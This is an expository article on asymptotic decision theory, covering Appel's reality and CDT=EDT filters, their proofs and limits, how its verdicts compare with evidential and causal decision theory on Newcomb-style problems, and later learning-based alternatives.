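| Embedder that both drivers use | Share of days | What they do | Real average payoff | Delusion embedder's payoff for going straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 90% | Each swerves with probability 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Delusion | 10% | Both go straight | 0 | 0 |
| All days | 100% | | 0.729 | 0.81 |

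ADT earns 0.729 a day, while according to either embedder, an agent that optimises for it would earn 0.81. After 1,000 days, ADT is 81 behind either argmax agent. Even always swerving would do better than ADT, since it earns 0.8 a day when both copies do it.

The delusion embedder's estimate of 0.81 is a correct average over all days, but going straight has a high payoff only on the days when ADT doesn't go straight. When ADT follows the delusion embedder, the other driver does too, and they crash. The reality filter can't detect this because it checks only the embedder's estimate of the payoff for ADT itself, and the delusion embedder's estimate of that, 0.729, is correct.

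Appel was "moderately sure" that the mixture of 90% and 10% is the only stable outcome, but did not prove it. Appel also suspected, without proof, that the delusion embedder is regret-free. If it isn't, the game falls outside the conjecture and can't refute it. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* calls the game a counterexample but doesn't prove that the embedder is regret-free either.

There is some reason to doubt it. Suppose a third embedder assigns F_t(am_F) to going straight, G_t(am_G) to swerving, and nothing to consulting the generator. Its argmax agent compares the same two quantities as ADT does. If both comparisons always came out the same way, this agent would go straight when ADT used the copy embedder and swerve when ADT used the delusion embedder. It would then earn 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.89 in the delusion embedder, where that embedder's own argmax agent expects only 0.81, so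 the delusion embedder would not be regret-free. But the quantities are almost equal, and an inductor's small errors could make the two agents choose differently, so this doesn't settle the question. Either way, ADT earns less in this game than it could, and the original filter doesn't prevent this.

### Checking each choice separately

Appel's repair replaces the reality filter with a stricter one and adds another test. Write c_G for the event that ADT uses embedder G on day t, and so copies am_G. To test an embedder F, the new reality filter adds up its errors over all the embedders that ADT might use:

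Σ_G P_t(c_G) · |E_t[F_t(ADT_t) | c_G] − E_t[U_t | c_G]|

F passes if this total is below a tolerance that shrinks to zero. The old filter checked only whether F was right on average, so errors in opposite directions could cancel. Suppose ADT uses each of two embedders half the time and actually gets 0.4 with one and 0.6 with the other. An embedder that swaps these payoffs still predicts the correct average of 0.5, so it passes the old filter. In the new filter, its total error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2.

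Conditional estimates can be badly wrong when the condition is unlikely, which is how a rich trader manipulated the 2016 agent. The weights P_t(c_G) limit the effect of such errors. If ADT has a 0.1% chance of using G, even the largest possible error about that case adds only 0.001 to the total.

Any two embedders that pass must therefore roughly agree about what ADT would get from any embedder it is at all likely to use. This rules out some misleading models, but not the delusion embedder. In the chicken example, both embedders correctly predict 0.81 on days when ADT uses the copy embedder and a crash on days when it uses the delusion embedder.

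### The CDT=EDT filter

The delusion embedder is distinctive because it gives two different values to the same choice. If the input is "go straight", it returns 0.81 on average. If the input is ADT, and we consider only the days when ADT uses this embedder and goes straight, it returns about 0. The second value better predicts what ADT will get.

These two values correspond to the two classical theories. Inserting an act into a function while leaving everything else in place resembles CDT's method. Inserting the agent and conditioning on its choice resembles EDT's, since the choice then counts as evidence about what the other driver is doing. Appel's added test, the CDT=EDT filter, requires the two values to match for any embedder that ADT is likely to use. It admits F only if

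P_t(c_F) · |E_t[F_t(am_F)] − E_t[F_t(ADT_t) | c_F]|

is below another tolerance that shrinks to zero.

For the copy embedder both values are 0.81, so it passes. For the delusion embedder the result is 0.1 × |0.81 − 0| = 0.081, so it fails once the tolerance is below 0.081. ADT may still use the delusion embedder occasionally. If it does so with a small probability q, the result is 0.9q(1 − q), so a tolerance of 0.009 allows this on about 1% of days. As the tolerance shrinks, the crashes become rarer and ADT's average approaches 0.81.

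Without the filter, if ADT rated every embedder by its conditional value, a rich trader could keep ADT from ever using F, just as one kept the agent of 2016 from taking the $10. The filter has no effect on an embedder that ADT almost never uses, so such an embedder keeps its unconditional estimate, E_t[F_t(am_F)], which no trader can hold down indefinitely. Once ADT starts to use the embedder regularly, the conditional estimate becomes reliable, and the unconditional estimate has to agree with it.

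The idea behind the filter came from Demski, who was arguing at the time that a rational follower of CDT should give each act the same value as EDT does. *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (Demski, 2018) bases this on the learning principle that an agent's estimates of its acts' consequences should not contain errors that someone could systematically correct. One example takes the game of matching pennies in which a CDT agent always loses but expects 1/2 from each side of the coin, and adds the option of declining to play and receiving 1/4. The agent keeps playing because it still expects 1/2.

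Demski prefers to say that the agent has a bad account of what its actions would lead to, rather than call the game unfair and excuse the agent. Appel's revision between September and October fits this view. The September conjecture excluded embedders in which the argmax agent has regrets, while the October filter lets ADT reject a model whose predictions fail whenever ADT acts on them.

Demski cautions that the principle concerns only acts the agent keeps taking, so it doesn't constrain beliefs about acts the agent never takes. In XOR blackmail, a CDT agent refuses to pay and an EDT agent pays. Each correctly predicts what follows from its own act, and neither ever tests its belief about the other act. Similarly, an embedder that ADT never uses can pass the CDT=EDT filter no matter how inconsistent it is.

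### The theorem and what it assumes

With both filters in place, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* proves a version of the conjecture. It no longer requires the embedders to be regret-free. Instead, the list must contain an embedder F that meets four conditions:

1. The inductor learns the agent's payoffs, so the average of E_t[U_t] − U_t over all days so far goes to zero.
2. The inductor learns how well the argmax agent for F does in F, so the average of E_t[F_t(am_F)] − F_t(am_F) also goes to zero.
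3. F's score in the new reality filter goes to 1.
4. F's score in the CDT=EDT filter goes to 1.

ADT then has sublinear regret relative to the argmax agent for F:

limsup_{T→∞} (1/T) · Σ_{t=1}^{T} (F_t(am_F) − U_t) ≤ 0

In chicken, the copy embedder can play the part of F, and the theorem then says that ADT's long-run average is at least 0.81.

The first condition is the most plausible, because fast feedback soon exposes the inductor's mistakes, but Appel could not derive it from the logical induction criterion. The natural argument uses a trader that stakes a fraction of its wealth each day in proportion to its advantage. To do this safely, the trader needs to have a figure for its worst-case loss, which an ordinary trader can't compute. If each trader were given this figure, the condition would follow.

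The second condition is harder to justify, because the inductor may rarely learn what am_F would have earned. When answers arrive slowly, an inductor's average error can keep fluctuating even if every price is reasonable, as in the example with blocks of sentences that share a truth value. Appel therefore has to assume that the environment is "nice" enough to prevent this.

Appel adapts the earlier argument about the true embedder to the new reality filter. The argument now also requires the deductive process to output ADT's act promptly. As with the original filter, the gap shrinks to zero, but it might shrink more slowly than the tolerance, in which case F would fail.

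Nothing guarantees the fourth condition. The delusion embedder describes the real game as accurately as the copy embedder does, but it fails the condition. Appel's defence is that in the known examples where an accurate embedder fails, another equally accurate embedder passes, one in which the agent's choice also affects what the opponent does. In chicken, this is the copy embedder. In the evil problem, it is the version in which Omega predicts whoever is choosing. But this is a pattern in a few small examples rather than a theorem, and the designer still has to put the right embedder on the list.

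The benchmark is also weak in some problems. In the original evil problem, suppose the only embedder on the list is the one in which Omega predicts the argmax agent. ADT then copies the argmax agent every day and so has no regret relative to it. But ADT earns $5.05 a day, while always taking the blank box would earn $505. The theorem guarantees only that ADT will do as well as the argmax agent, and because of the error in the 2016 proof, there was no longer a general reason to think that the argmax agent does well.

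The result still improves on the September version, because it gives ADT a guarantee in a game where that version fell short. In an appeal for donations that November, MIRI (2018) described Appel's two posts as "incremental progress" on how an agent can learn what its other options would lead to. It called these and other recent results small compared with two papers its researchers were preparing.

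### The three cases of the proof

By the first two conditions, the average payoffs of ADT and the argmax agent each approach the average of the inductor's forecasts for them, so it is enough to show that the forecast of U_t doesn't keep falling short of the forecast for F, E_t[F_t(am_F)]. Suppose that it falls short by more than ε on infinitely many "bad" days. With n embedders on the list, call an embedder "likely" on a given day if ADT's probability of using it is above ε/(4n). The unlikely embedders then have a total probability of at most ε/4. Every day falls into one of three cases.

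In one case, a likely embedder clearly fails a filter, and F promises a substantial payoff. The failing embedder has a rating of about zero, while F passes both filters and has a high rating, so ADT won't use the failing one. But the market still assigns "ADT uses this embedder" a probability above the threshold, so a trader can sell shares in it and keep the money. If this happened on infinitely many days, the trader would exploit the market, so it happens on only finitely many.

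**A likely embedder clearly fails a filter, but F's promise is very small.** If the promise is less than ε/2, the forecast is less than ε/2 below it, because payoffs can't be negative. So this isn't a bad day.

**No likely embedder clearly fails a filter.** All but finitely many of the bad days must be of this kind. The proof now compares the forecast with F's promise in four steps:

1. The forecast of U_t is approximately the average of the conditional forecasts E_t[U_t | c_G], weighted by ADT's probability of using each embedder G. Appel proves this as a separate lemma.
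2. By the new reality filter, E_t[U_t | c_G] is close to E_t[G_t(ADT_t) | c_G]. In other words, each likely embedder correctly predicts what ADT gets when ADT uses it.
3. By the CDT=EDT filter, that prediction is close to the embedder's promise, E_t[G_t(am_G)].
4. ADT is optimistic, so any embedder it is likely to use must promise at least about as much as F. If one promised clearly less, a trader could profit by betting that ADT would not use it.

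The forecast is therefore at least about as high as F's promise, minus a small loss from the unlikely embedders. This contradicts the assumption that the forecast was more than ε lower.

For example, suppose F promises 0.7, and ADT uses F with probability 40% and G with probability 60%. G must promise at least about 0.7, or ADT would not use it so often. The filters ensure that ADT gets what each embedder promises on the days it uses that embedder, so its overall average is also at least about 0.7. With only the original filter, the argument fails at step 3 in chicken, because the delusion embedder promises 0.81 but ADT gets nothing on the days it uses that embedder.

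Appel noticed that the proof needs only part of the new reality filter, since step 2 checks each embedder only on the days when ADT uses that same embedder. A single combined filter would therefore be enough:

P_t(c_F) · |E_t[F_t(am_F)] − E_t[U_t | c_F]|

This checks whether ADT gets what F predicts when it does what F recommends. It resembles Demski's 2017 suggestion to test an embedder on the policy that the agent finally selects. Demski's test would reject the copy embedder if both drivers were going straight every day, but the combined filter would not, because an agent that never uses the copy embedder gives c_F a probability near zero. The embedder therefore passes, and the agent tries it.

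Appel still preferred to keep the full reality filter. The combined version ignores what F predicts for days when ADT uses another embedder, and a wrong prediction about those days is useful evidence against F.

### Four obstacles to a growing list

The theorem covers only a fixed, finite list of embedders, so it helps an agent only if the agent's designer has already thought of a suitable one. Appel hoped to let the list grow, but there were four obstacles.

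The lemma behind step 1 fails. It relies on a theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues about combinations of shares, and that theorem requires the total number of shares to stay below a fixed limit. Here the combination includes shares for every embedder on the list, so the total grows without limit as the list does.

The argument for the first case also weakens as n grows, because the trader's minimum sale price, ε/(4n), shrinks. If the list has t embedders on day t, the trader may earn only ε/(4t) each time a likely embedder fails. If this happens only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the trader earns less than ε/2 in total and does not exploit the market. Appel thought that considering all the failing embedders together could fix this. Even if each one's probability was tiny, a trader might still be able to exploit the market unless their total probability went to zero.

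The errors that the filters permit also add up, so the tolerances have to shrink faster than the list grows. These errors enter the proof at steps 2 and 3, where each embedder may contribute one error from each filter.

The largest obstacle is still that the true embedder must pass these increasingly strict filters, and nobody knows how fast its gap shrinks. Appel had not very carefully checked the proof that the gap goes to zero for a finite list, and the proof might not hold for a growing one. The repaired theorem assumes that the true embedder passes instead of proving it, and Appel acknowledged that this assumption seems to contain the hard part of the problem.

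## How its choices compare with those of evidential and causal decision theory

Under both ADT and CDT, an agent evaluates an option by putting it into a model and reading off the payoff, but the theories differ over what else in the model changes. A follower of CDT changes only what the act causes, so in Newcomb's problem the prediction stays fixed. An ADT embedder can put the strategy everywhere the agent's choice matters, including in the predictor's calculation, so the prediction changes with it. In Appel's version, the embedder receives only the act a strategy chooses, but it can still use that act in several places, as the copy embedder does in the game of chicken.

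Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar agent in 2017 and decided that it gained them nothing. Under their own theory, functional decision theory (FDT), an agent imagines her decision procedure giving a different output, along with everything that depends on that output. In the variant they rejected, she works out what she would earn with each of a list of other procedures and copies the best. But a predictor examines the procedure she really uses, which is the one that goes through the list. She therefore has to imagine the predictor reacting as if that procedure behaved like the one she copies, and she still needs a method for doing so. ADT also lacks such a method, so its designer supplies one by writing the embedder.

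EDT ranks acts by conditional expectations, while ADT ranks strategies by unconditional ones. Since October 2018, ADT has used conditional expectations only to check its embedders. The difference matters in the cosmic ray problem, also from Yudkowsky and Soares, in which an agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray reverses her choice, in which case she has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If an EDT agent almost always takes the $1, she treats taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit her, so she values it at −$900 and keeps taking the $1. An embedder that draws the ray at random, independently of the strategy, gives "always take the $100" a value of about $100, so ADT takes the $100, as CDT does.

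### Verdicts on six problems

| Problem | EDT | CDT | ADT, and why | Status of ADT's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box, because the prediction in the embedder responds to the strategy | Derived, if such an embedder is on the list |
| ASP | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box, for the same reason | Derived, if the list also leaves out embedders with a fixed prediction |
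| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuses to pay | Refuses to pay | Pays, because the driver in the embedder rescues only those who will pay | Appel asserted it with 90% confidence; it follows if the embedder starts in the desert |
| XOR blackmail | Pays | Refuses | Refuses, because paying only brings more letters | Appel asserted it with 90% confidence; it follows if the embedder starts before the letter |
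| Smoking lesion | Refrains | Smokes | Smokes, because experience refutes the model in which refraining helps | Derived, with the filters of October 2018 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses, because the inductor already knows the digit | Derived |

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, an embedder F in which the prediction responds to the agent's choice gives $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, as EDT does. Suppose the list also contains G, which holds the real prediction fixed, as CDT does. G's estimate is always $1,000 higher for taking both boxes, and it is never wrong about the agent itself. But if the predictor can foresee which days ADT will use G, the opaque box is nearly always empty on those days. ADT then averages $11,000, while G's estimate was almost $1,000,000. G fails the check of October 2018, so ADT uses it less as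 the tolerance shrinks, and ADT's average approaches $990,000.

### Parfit's hitchhiker and XOR blackmail

The hitchhiker problem comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the promise but can detect a lie with 99% accuracy. Being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once she is safe, a follower of CDT refuses to pay because paying can no longer cause anything good. A follower of EDT refuses because, given that she is already in the city, paying is only evidence that she will be $1,000 poorer. Both know this about themselves in the desert, so neither can promise honestly, and the driver nearly always leaves them there.

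An embedder that covers the whole episode gives "always pay" an average loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. It gives "always refuse" an average loss of $990,000, so ADT pays. If the embedder instead begins in the city, refusing costs nothing, so ADT refuses too.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of XOR blackmail, an agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if either the rumour is false and she will pay, or the rumour is true and she will refuse. Suppose the chance of termites is 1%.

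| Policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving a letter | Letter comes, she loses $1,000 | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | No letter, she loses nothing | Letter comes, she loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Refusing is better by $990 on average. But once the letter has come, a follower of EDT reasons that she has no termites and loses $1,000 if she pays, and has termites and loses $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she pays. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that perfect self-knowledge doesn't stop her from paying, though it can lead EDT to the right choice in the smoking lesion problem. A follower of CDT refuses, because paying can't remove termites.

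An ADT agent whose embedder covers the whole episode compares the two averages and refuses. Appel gave no derivation for this verdict or for the hitchhiker, and both face a difficulty because Appel's definitions have the agent choose one act a day and don't provide for anything it learns partway through. Suppose the inductor has already processed the letter when ADT chooses. It then forecasts a loss of $1,000,000 for an agent that refuses, but the whole-episode embedder predicts an average loss of $10,000, so that embedder fails the reality filter. Another embedder might start with the letter and return no termites for agents that pay and termites for agents that refuse. It would be right every time, and it predicts a loss of only $1,000 for paying. With that embedder on its list, ADT pays, as EDT does.

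ADT gives the verdicts Appel expected only if the designer makes the agent choose a policy before the driver or the predictor acts. Agents that follow EDT or CDT would also do well in both problems if they could commit to a policy that early, so ADT's advantage here comes from when it chooses. Demski likewise thinks that XOR blackmail belongs with problems for updateless theories, because the predictor in effect shows a copy of the agent a letter that may never be sent, whereas in Newcomb's problem the copy faces the same situation as the agent.

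The same is true of counterfactual mugging with an ordinary coin. If the embedder tosses the coin again and ADT chooses before seeing the result, a policy of paying is worth $4,950, so ADT pays. If the problem uses a digit of π instead of a coin, the embedder can't generate a new result, so ADT refuses to pay.

### The smoking lesion

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the smoking lesion problem, smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Of people with the lesion, 99% get cancer, compared with 1% of those without it. ADT needs a repeated problem, so suppose each day is a separate case with a 20% chance of the lesion.

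An embedder F draws the lesion at random, whatever the agent does. The chance of escaping cancer is then 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.794, so refraining is worth $794,000 and smoking $795,000. A competing embedder, G, treats smoking as proof of the lesion and refraining as proof of its absence, so it values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000.

ADT may start with G, which predicts a higher payoff, but G fails the reality filter whether the agent always refrains or always smokes. An agent that always refrains averages $794,000, while G predicts $990,000. One that always smokes averages $795,000, while G predicts $11,000. The lesion differs from a predictor because the rate of cancer stays the same when ADT changes its behaviour.

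The original filter has a loophole here. If the agent smokes on exactly 20% of days, G correctly predicts that the agent gets an average of $794,200, but is badly wrong about both acts. An agent could therefore get stuck refraining on most days. The October 2018 filter closes the loophole by checking the embedder separately for each choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers drop the smoking lesion problem. They object that the agent has to choose without knowing her own desires, and that if everyone around her followed EDT, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation. ADT can at least learn this in a repeated version of the problem.

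### Demski's case that the two theories should agree

The CDT=EDT filter, which removes G from Newcomb's problem, grew out of Demski's argument that CDT and EDT should assign the same value to each act. According to *CDT=EDT?*, which introduces a series of Demski's posts, the idea dates to mid-2017, when Demski found grounds to reject every argument that had seemed to favour CDT. In its review of 2017, MIRI (2018) listed a better understanding of how the two theories relate among its most significant results in decision theory.

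Demski uses "CDT" for any theory that rates an act a by a counterfactual expectation, cdt(a), meaning the payoff to expect if the agent did a. The counterfactual may follow logical links, such as those between two copies of a program, as well as physical causes. The conditional expectation is edt(a). *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)* gives four assumptions under which the two are equal:

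- One Bayes net, a diagram of which variables depend on which, correctly describes both the probabilities and the causes.
- Every act has a positive probability, or its conditional value is the limit of values calculated with positive probabilities.
- The agent knows the probability with which it will choose each act.
- Nothing influences the act except those probabilities.

An agent that knows these probabilities learns nothing about earlier events from the act it ends up taking. The act is then evidence only for what it causes, so cdt(a) = edt(a). Demski considers the last assumption the weakest. A commenter raised the case of two distant copies of a deterministic agent, whose acts are perfectly correlated though neither act can cause the other. Demski replied that each copy should think of itself as controlling the other through logic. This reply helps only someone who already accepts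 that kind of control, and most defenders of CDT don't.

The betting argument needs no such assumption about what influences the act. *Dutch-Booking CDT* gives an early version using the Death in Damascus problem. A man learns that Death will come for him tomorrow and has perfectly predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo. If he follows CDT, he treats Death's location as independent of his choice and ends up giving each city a probability of about 50%.

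1. As he chooses a city, a bookmaker offers him a bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if he survives. By his causal estimate he has a 50% chance of surviving, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, and he accepts.
2. Once he has chosen, the bookmaker offers him 0.5 to take on a debt of 3 that he must pay if he survives. He now knows that he will die, so he accepts.
3. The two bets cancel out, and he has lost 0.5 whatever happens.

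In 2020 Demski extended this to any act with a positive probability for which the two values differ. The follower of CDT who always loses at matching pennies still has a causal estimate of 0.5 for heads. Before choosing, she can pay 0.02 for a contract that pays 0.5 − U if she plays heads, where U is her payoff. She knows U will be 0 if she plays heads, so if she gives heads a 50% chance, the contract is worth 0.25 to her and she buys it. When she chooses, she switches to her causal estimate, which makes the contract worthless to her, and she sells it back for 0.01. She loses 0.01 whether she plays heads or tails, and the bookmaker needs no information that she lacks.

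The less likely the act is, the less a bookmaker can win this way. The argument therefore only weakly constrains estimates for rare acts, and it doesn't constrain estimates for acts that the agent is certain not to take. One commenter objected that if an act has positive probability only because a rule forces the agent to explore, the agent never weighs that act as a choice, and the second half of the trade fails. Demski answered that CDT is supposed to work well for such agents too, and that following it here would lose them money.

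*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) reaches a similar result with a single purchase. A buyer may take one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box she predicted he would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of holding the money, so he loses $0.25 on average. But at least one box always holds money, so before choosing he must give one of them at least a 50% chance. CDT values that box at 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more, so he buys. If the seller offers the day before to cancel the sale for $0.20, a buyer who follows CDT accepts because he expects to lose $0.25 otherwise, even though he could decline to buy a box for free.

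### Replies from defenders of CDT

A defender might deny that anyone could predict a follower of CDT this well. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the seller only has to do slightly better than chance if she adjusts the amount in the boxes. They add that anyone with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

A more fundamental reply is that cdt(a) and edt(a) measure different things, so there is no reason to expect them to be equal. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco defends CDT and distinguishes two ways of supposing that one does an act. One is conditioning, which is also how an agent should revise her beliefs when she learns something. The other is imaging, which moves the probability of each possible situation to the most similar situation in which she does the act. Before choosing, she wants to know what the act would bring about, which is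 a separate matter from what she would believe on learning that she had done it.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a related point in *On Functional Decision Theory*, using a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the box that might have held the million is visibly empty. Someone who took only that box would get nothing, however rich other one-boxers are. Schwarz allows that "you would get a million" has a true reading when the predictor is very reliable, but considers the ordinary reading more natural. Schwarz also questions whether followers of CDT do worse. Someone who already faces a blackmailer does better by paying $1 than by accepting ruin. Over a lifetime, a selfish agent might do better with FDT in a world like ours, but Schwarz would rather build a follower of CDT who cares about other people.

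Schwarz responds to the sure-loss arguments by rejecting a principle that many of them rely on, that if a plan has the highest expected utility, each of its acts must also have the highest expected utility when the time comes to perform it. Under CDT, a plan's value can depend on whether the agent expects to follow it. In the example with two boxes, buying the left box looks best to a man who expects to buy the right one, but no longer looks best once he decides to buy the left. Schwarz therefore doesn't take a conflict between Monday's judgement and Tuesday's as a sign of irrationality. His position is consistent, but the agent still pays $0.20 and gets nothing in return.

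Other philosophers want to remove the conflict and keep CDT. Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, describes the dispute over counterexamples as an impasse and tries to replace intuitions about cases with a general principle. Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, attributes the problem in Spencer's example to a mismatch between how causal theorists value present and future acts, and suggests a version of CDT without that mismatch.

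A follower of CDT might also take one box because, as Neal argues, she may be the predictor's simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate that if she gives this a probability of 50%, taking one box is worth $499,500 more than taking both (0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000). They extend the method to many other problems, but only where the prediction varies continuously with the agent's policy. The 2016 version of ADT needed a similar condition.

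Demski also came to doubt that the betting argument favours EDT. *CDT=EDT=UDT*, from January 2019, points out that the argument works against agents whose earlier and later judgements conflict, and that followers of EDT have such conflicts too. For example, the hitchhiker in the desert would like to bind herself to pay later. The argument might therefore better support an updateless theory. Demski no longer endorses the post's proposed direction, but stands by most of its observations. In 2020 Demski partly defended the special treatment of CDT, because where payoffs depend only on acts actually taken, a follower of EDT never wants to bind her later self, while a follower of CDT wants to do so even in the original Newcomb's problem.

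### What the dispute means for ADT's filter

ADT can use the CDT=EDT filter without settling whether CDT or EDT is right. In chicken, the delusion embedder predicts a payoff of 0.81 for going straight, and the agent crashes every time it acts on that prediction. Someone who defends CDT could accept this and still hold that the embedder correctly describes what would happen if one driver alone changed course. The October 2018 theorem is about average payoffs, so it still holds despite that objection. But then failing the filter shows only that an embedder is a bad guide for ADT, and the embedder may still be an accurate model.

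A more serious problem is that the filter can't correct mistakes that EDT and CDT share, such as the one they make in ASP. In ASP, the agent knows the prediction, which is the market's price p for taking one box. Suppose the list contains F, in which the prediction responds to the strategy, and G, in which it stays at p. With the original reality filter, p settled near 0.999 and ADT lost only about $1,000 a day, but the result is much worse with the new filters.

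When ADT uses G and takes both boxes, it gets $1,000,000p + $1,000, exactly what G promised, so G passes both filters. When ADT uses F and takes one box, F predicts $1,000,000 and the agent gets $1,000,000p. When ADT uses G, F predicts $1,000, which is $1,000,000p too low. Weighted by how often each happens, F's total error in dollars is

p · 1,000,000(1 − p) + (1 − p) · 1,000,000p = 2,000,000 · p(1 − p)

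If p is 1, F has no error, but G's expected payoff is $1,000 higher, so ADT uses G. As p falls, F's error lowers F's rating faster than the fall in p lowers G's, so ADT keeps using G. F's rating recovers only when p is low enough to bring F's error back within the tolerance. With payoffs rescaled to between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.02, p settles near 0.01 and the agent averages about $11,000 a day. As the tolerance shrinks to zero, the agent's income falls towards $1,000 a day, which is what the 2016 agent ended up with.

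None of this happens if F is the only embedder on the list, because ADT then takes one box every day and F's error disappears. The designer of a repaired ADT agent therefore has to leave out G, the model a defender of CDT would call correct. Demski suspected in 2017 that a stricter test would make ADT behave like its predecessor in ASP. The betting argument has a similar consequence: when a strong predictor knows less than the agent does about what the agent will choose, a theory must either take both boxes or be open to a sure loss. Demski accepted this consequence in 2020 and called it unfortunate.

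## From 2019 to 2026: theories that learn without a fixed list of embedders

ADT's designer must list suitable embedders and, in ASP, leave out the misleading ones. In 2019 Demski and Kosoy debated whether an agent could learn enough about such problems by facing them repeatedly or would also have to reason about logic. Several theories published since then do not use a designer's list.

### The 2019 exchange about repeated problems

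Kosoy thought most decision theorists were wrong to give the agent a finished model of its situation and ask only how it should choose. A real agent has to learn its model, usually over many rounds. If Newcomb's problem repeats, any program that learns by trial and error will learn to take one box because that earns more money. It learns a model in which taking one box causes the money to be there, whatever the physical causes are. Demski agreed with much of this, and called ADT the first major proposal to treat decision problems as sequences, so that an agent can learn to handle them.

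They disagreed about ASP. Demski expected a learning agent to waver between taking one box and taking both. While it takes both, a model in which taking one box brings the million looks attractive, and while it takes one, a model in which the prediction is fixed and the other box adds $1,000 looks attractive. Demski thought this was connected to the way ADT fails.

Kosoy's answer depended on how the predictor works. If it learns from the agent's past choices, the agent discovers that taking one box for long enough fills the opaque box. If it only inspects the agent's source code, the agent learns to take both boxes, and Kosoy doubted that this is a fair problem. She had once joked about a "predictor" whose only instruction is to defect, with a code comment saying it defects only because it knows the other player will. If predictors can be arbitrarily weak, this program seems to count as one.

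Demski replied with the example of an agent that expects to face only one more such problem. It has nothing to gain in later rounds, so it takes both boxes, and even a weak predictor that has studied similar agents can predict this. An agent that predictably took one box would have earned more in that same round, so the loss doesn't come from caring too little about the future. Kosoy answered that the agent must have learned somehow that the predictor is reliable. If it learned this by meeting many predictors, it also learned that taking one box earns more money.

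Demski suggested instead that the agent practise in thought. Someone who knows the rules of chess can improve by working through positions she has never met in a real game. An agent could work through small imagined versions of ASP and notice that it does better by deciding early, while the predictor can still follow its reasoning. Kosoy thought an agent could learn this from real rounds if it could choose which programs to run. It might find that whenever it runs no programs that need a lot of computation and takes one box, the predictor fills the box. If nobody can exploit the predictor, the agent can't do better than that.

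Under both proposals, the agent does well by not calculating the prediction before it decides, as in policy selection. Both were sketches without proofs. Repetition is still a good answer when the predictor's response shows up in the agent's own experience, but a weaker one when the problem comes up only once.

### Hypotheses that recommend and promise

Oesterheld and colleagues replace the list of embedders with a much larger set of hypotheses. A hypothesis is a program that outputs a recommended option each day and a promised reward between 0 and 1 for taking it. It doesn't have to describe the predictor or the other options. The set can include every program that runs within a chosen time limit. Each day, the agent also outputs a choice and an estimate e_t of the reward r_t it will get.

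The theory leaves the rewards of untaken options undefined, so it can't measure regret against them. Oesterheld and colleagues defend this with a version of Newcomb's problem. If an agent takes option 1 with probability p, option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 pays p/4 more than that. An agent that always takes option 1 gets 0.75 a day but has a regret of 0.25 a day, because option 2 would have paid 1. Always taking option 2 brings in only 0.25 a day but leaves no regret, so an agent designed to minimise this kind of regret would choose the lower income.

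They call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

1. It does not overestimate. The average of e_t − r_t over all days so far goes to zero or less.
2. It covers every hypothesis. The agent rejects a hypothesis on any day when the hypothesis promises more than e_t. If it does so on infinitely many days, it must also have tested the hypothesis, by taking the recommended option, and the rewards must have fallen short.

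To make the second condition exact, let M be the set of test days and h_t the hypothesis's promise on day t. The record of the hypothesis up to day T is

L_T = Σ_{t in M, t ≤ T} (r_t − h_t)

If the agent keeps rejecting the hypothesis, L_T must go to minus infinity over the days T on which it does so.

Neither condition achieves much alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, however badly it chooses. But if it must also cover every hypothesis, it has to raise its estimate to match any promise it can't discredit, and its average income then has to match that estimate.

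Judging hypotheses only by the rewards that follow from them can mislead the agent, although it would be easier. Suppose the agent picks one number from a list each day and gets that number as its reward. One policy always picks the largest number, and another often picks a smaller one. If the agent tests the better policy on days when all the numbers are low, the worse policy may have the higher average. Comparing each reward with the hypothesis's promise for that day removes this bias.

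### An auction between hypotheses

An agent can meet both conditions by holding a daily auction. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small daily allowance. Each one's allowance adds up to infinity, so it can always afford another test eventually, but the average amount handed out per day shrinks to zero.

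Suppose that in the five-and-ten problem, the $5 is worth 0.5 and the $10 is worth 1. Hypothesis A recommends the $5 and falsely promises 0.9. Hypothesis B recommends the $10 and promises 1. A starts with 0.90 and B with 0.35, and each gets an allowance of 0.10 on each of these days.

| Day | A's wealth | B's wealth | A's bid | B's bid | Agent's choice and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.35 | $5, 0.5 |
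| 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.45 | $5, 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 | $5, 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 | $10, 1 |
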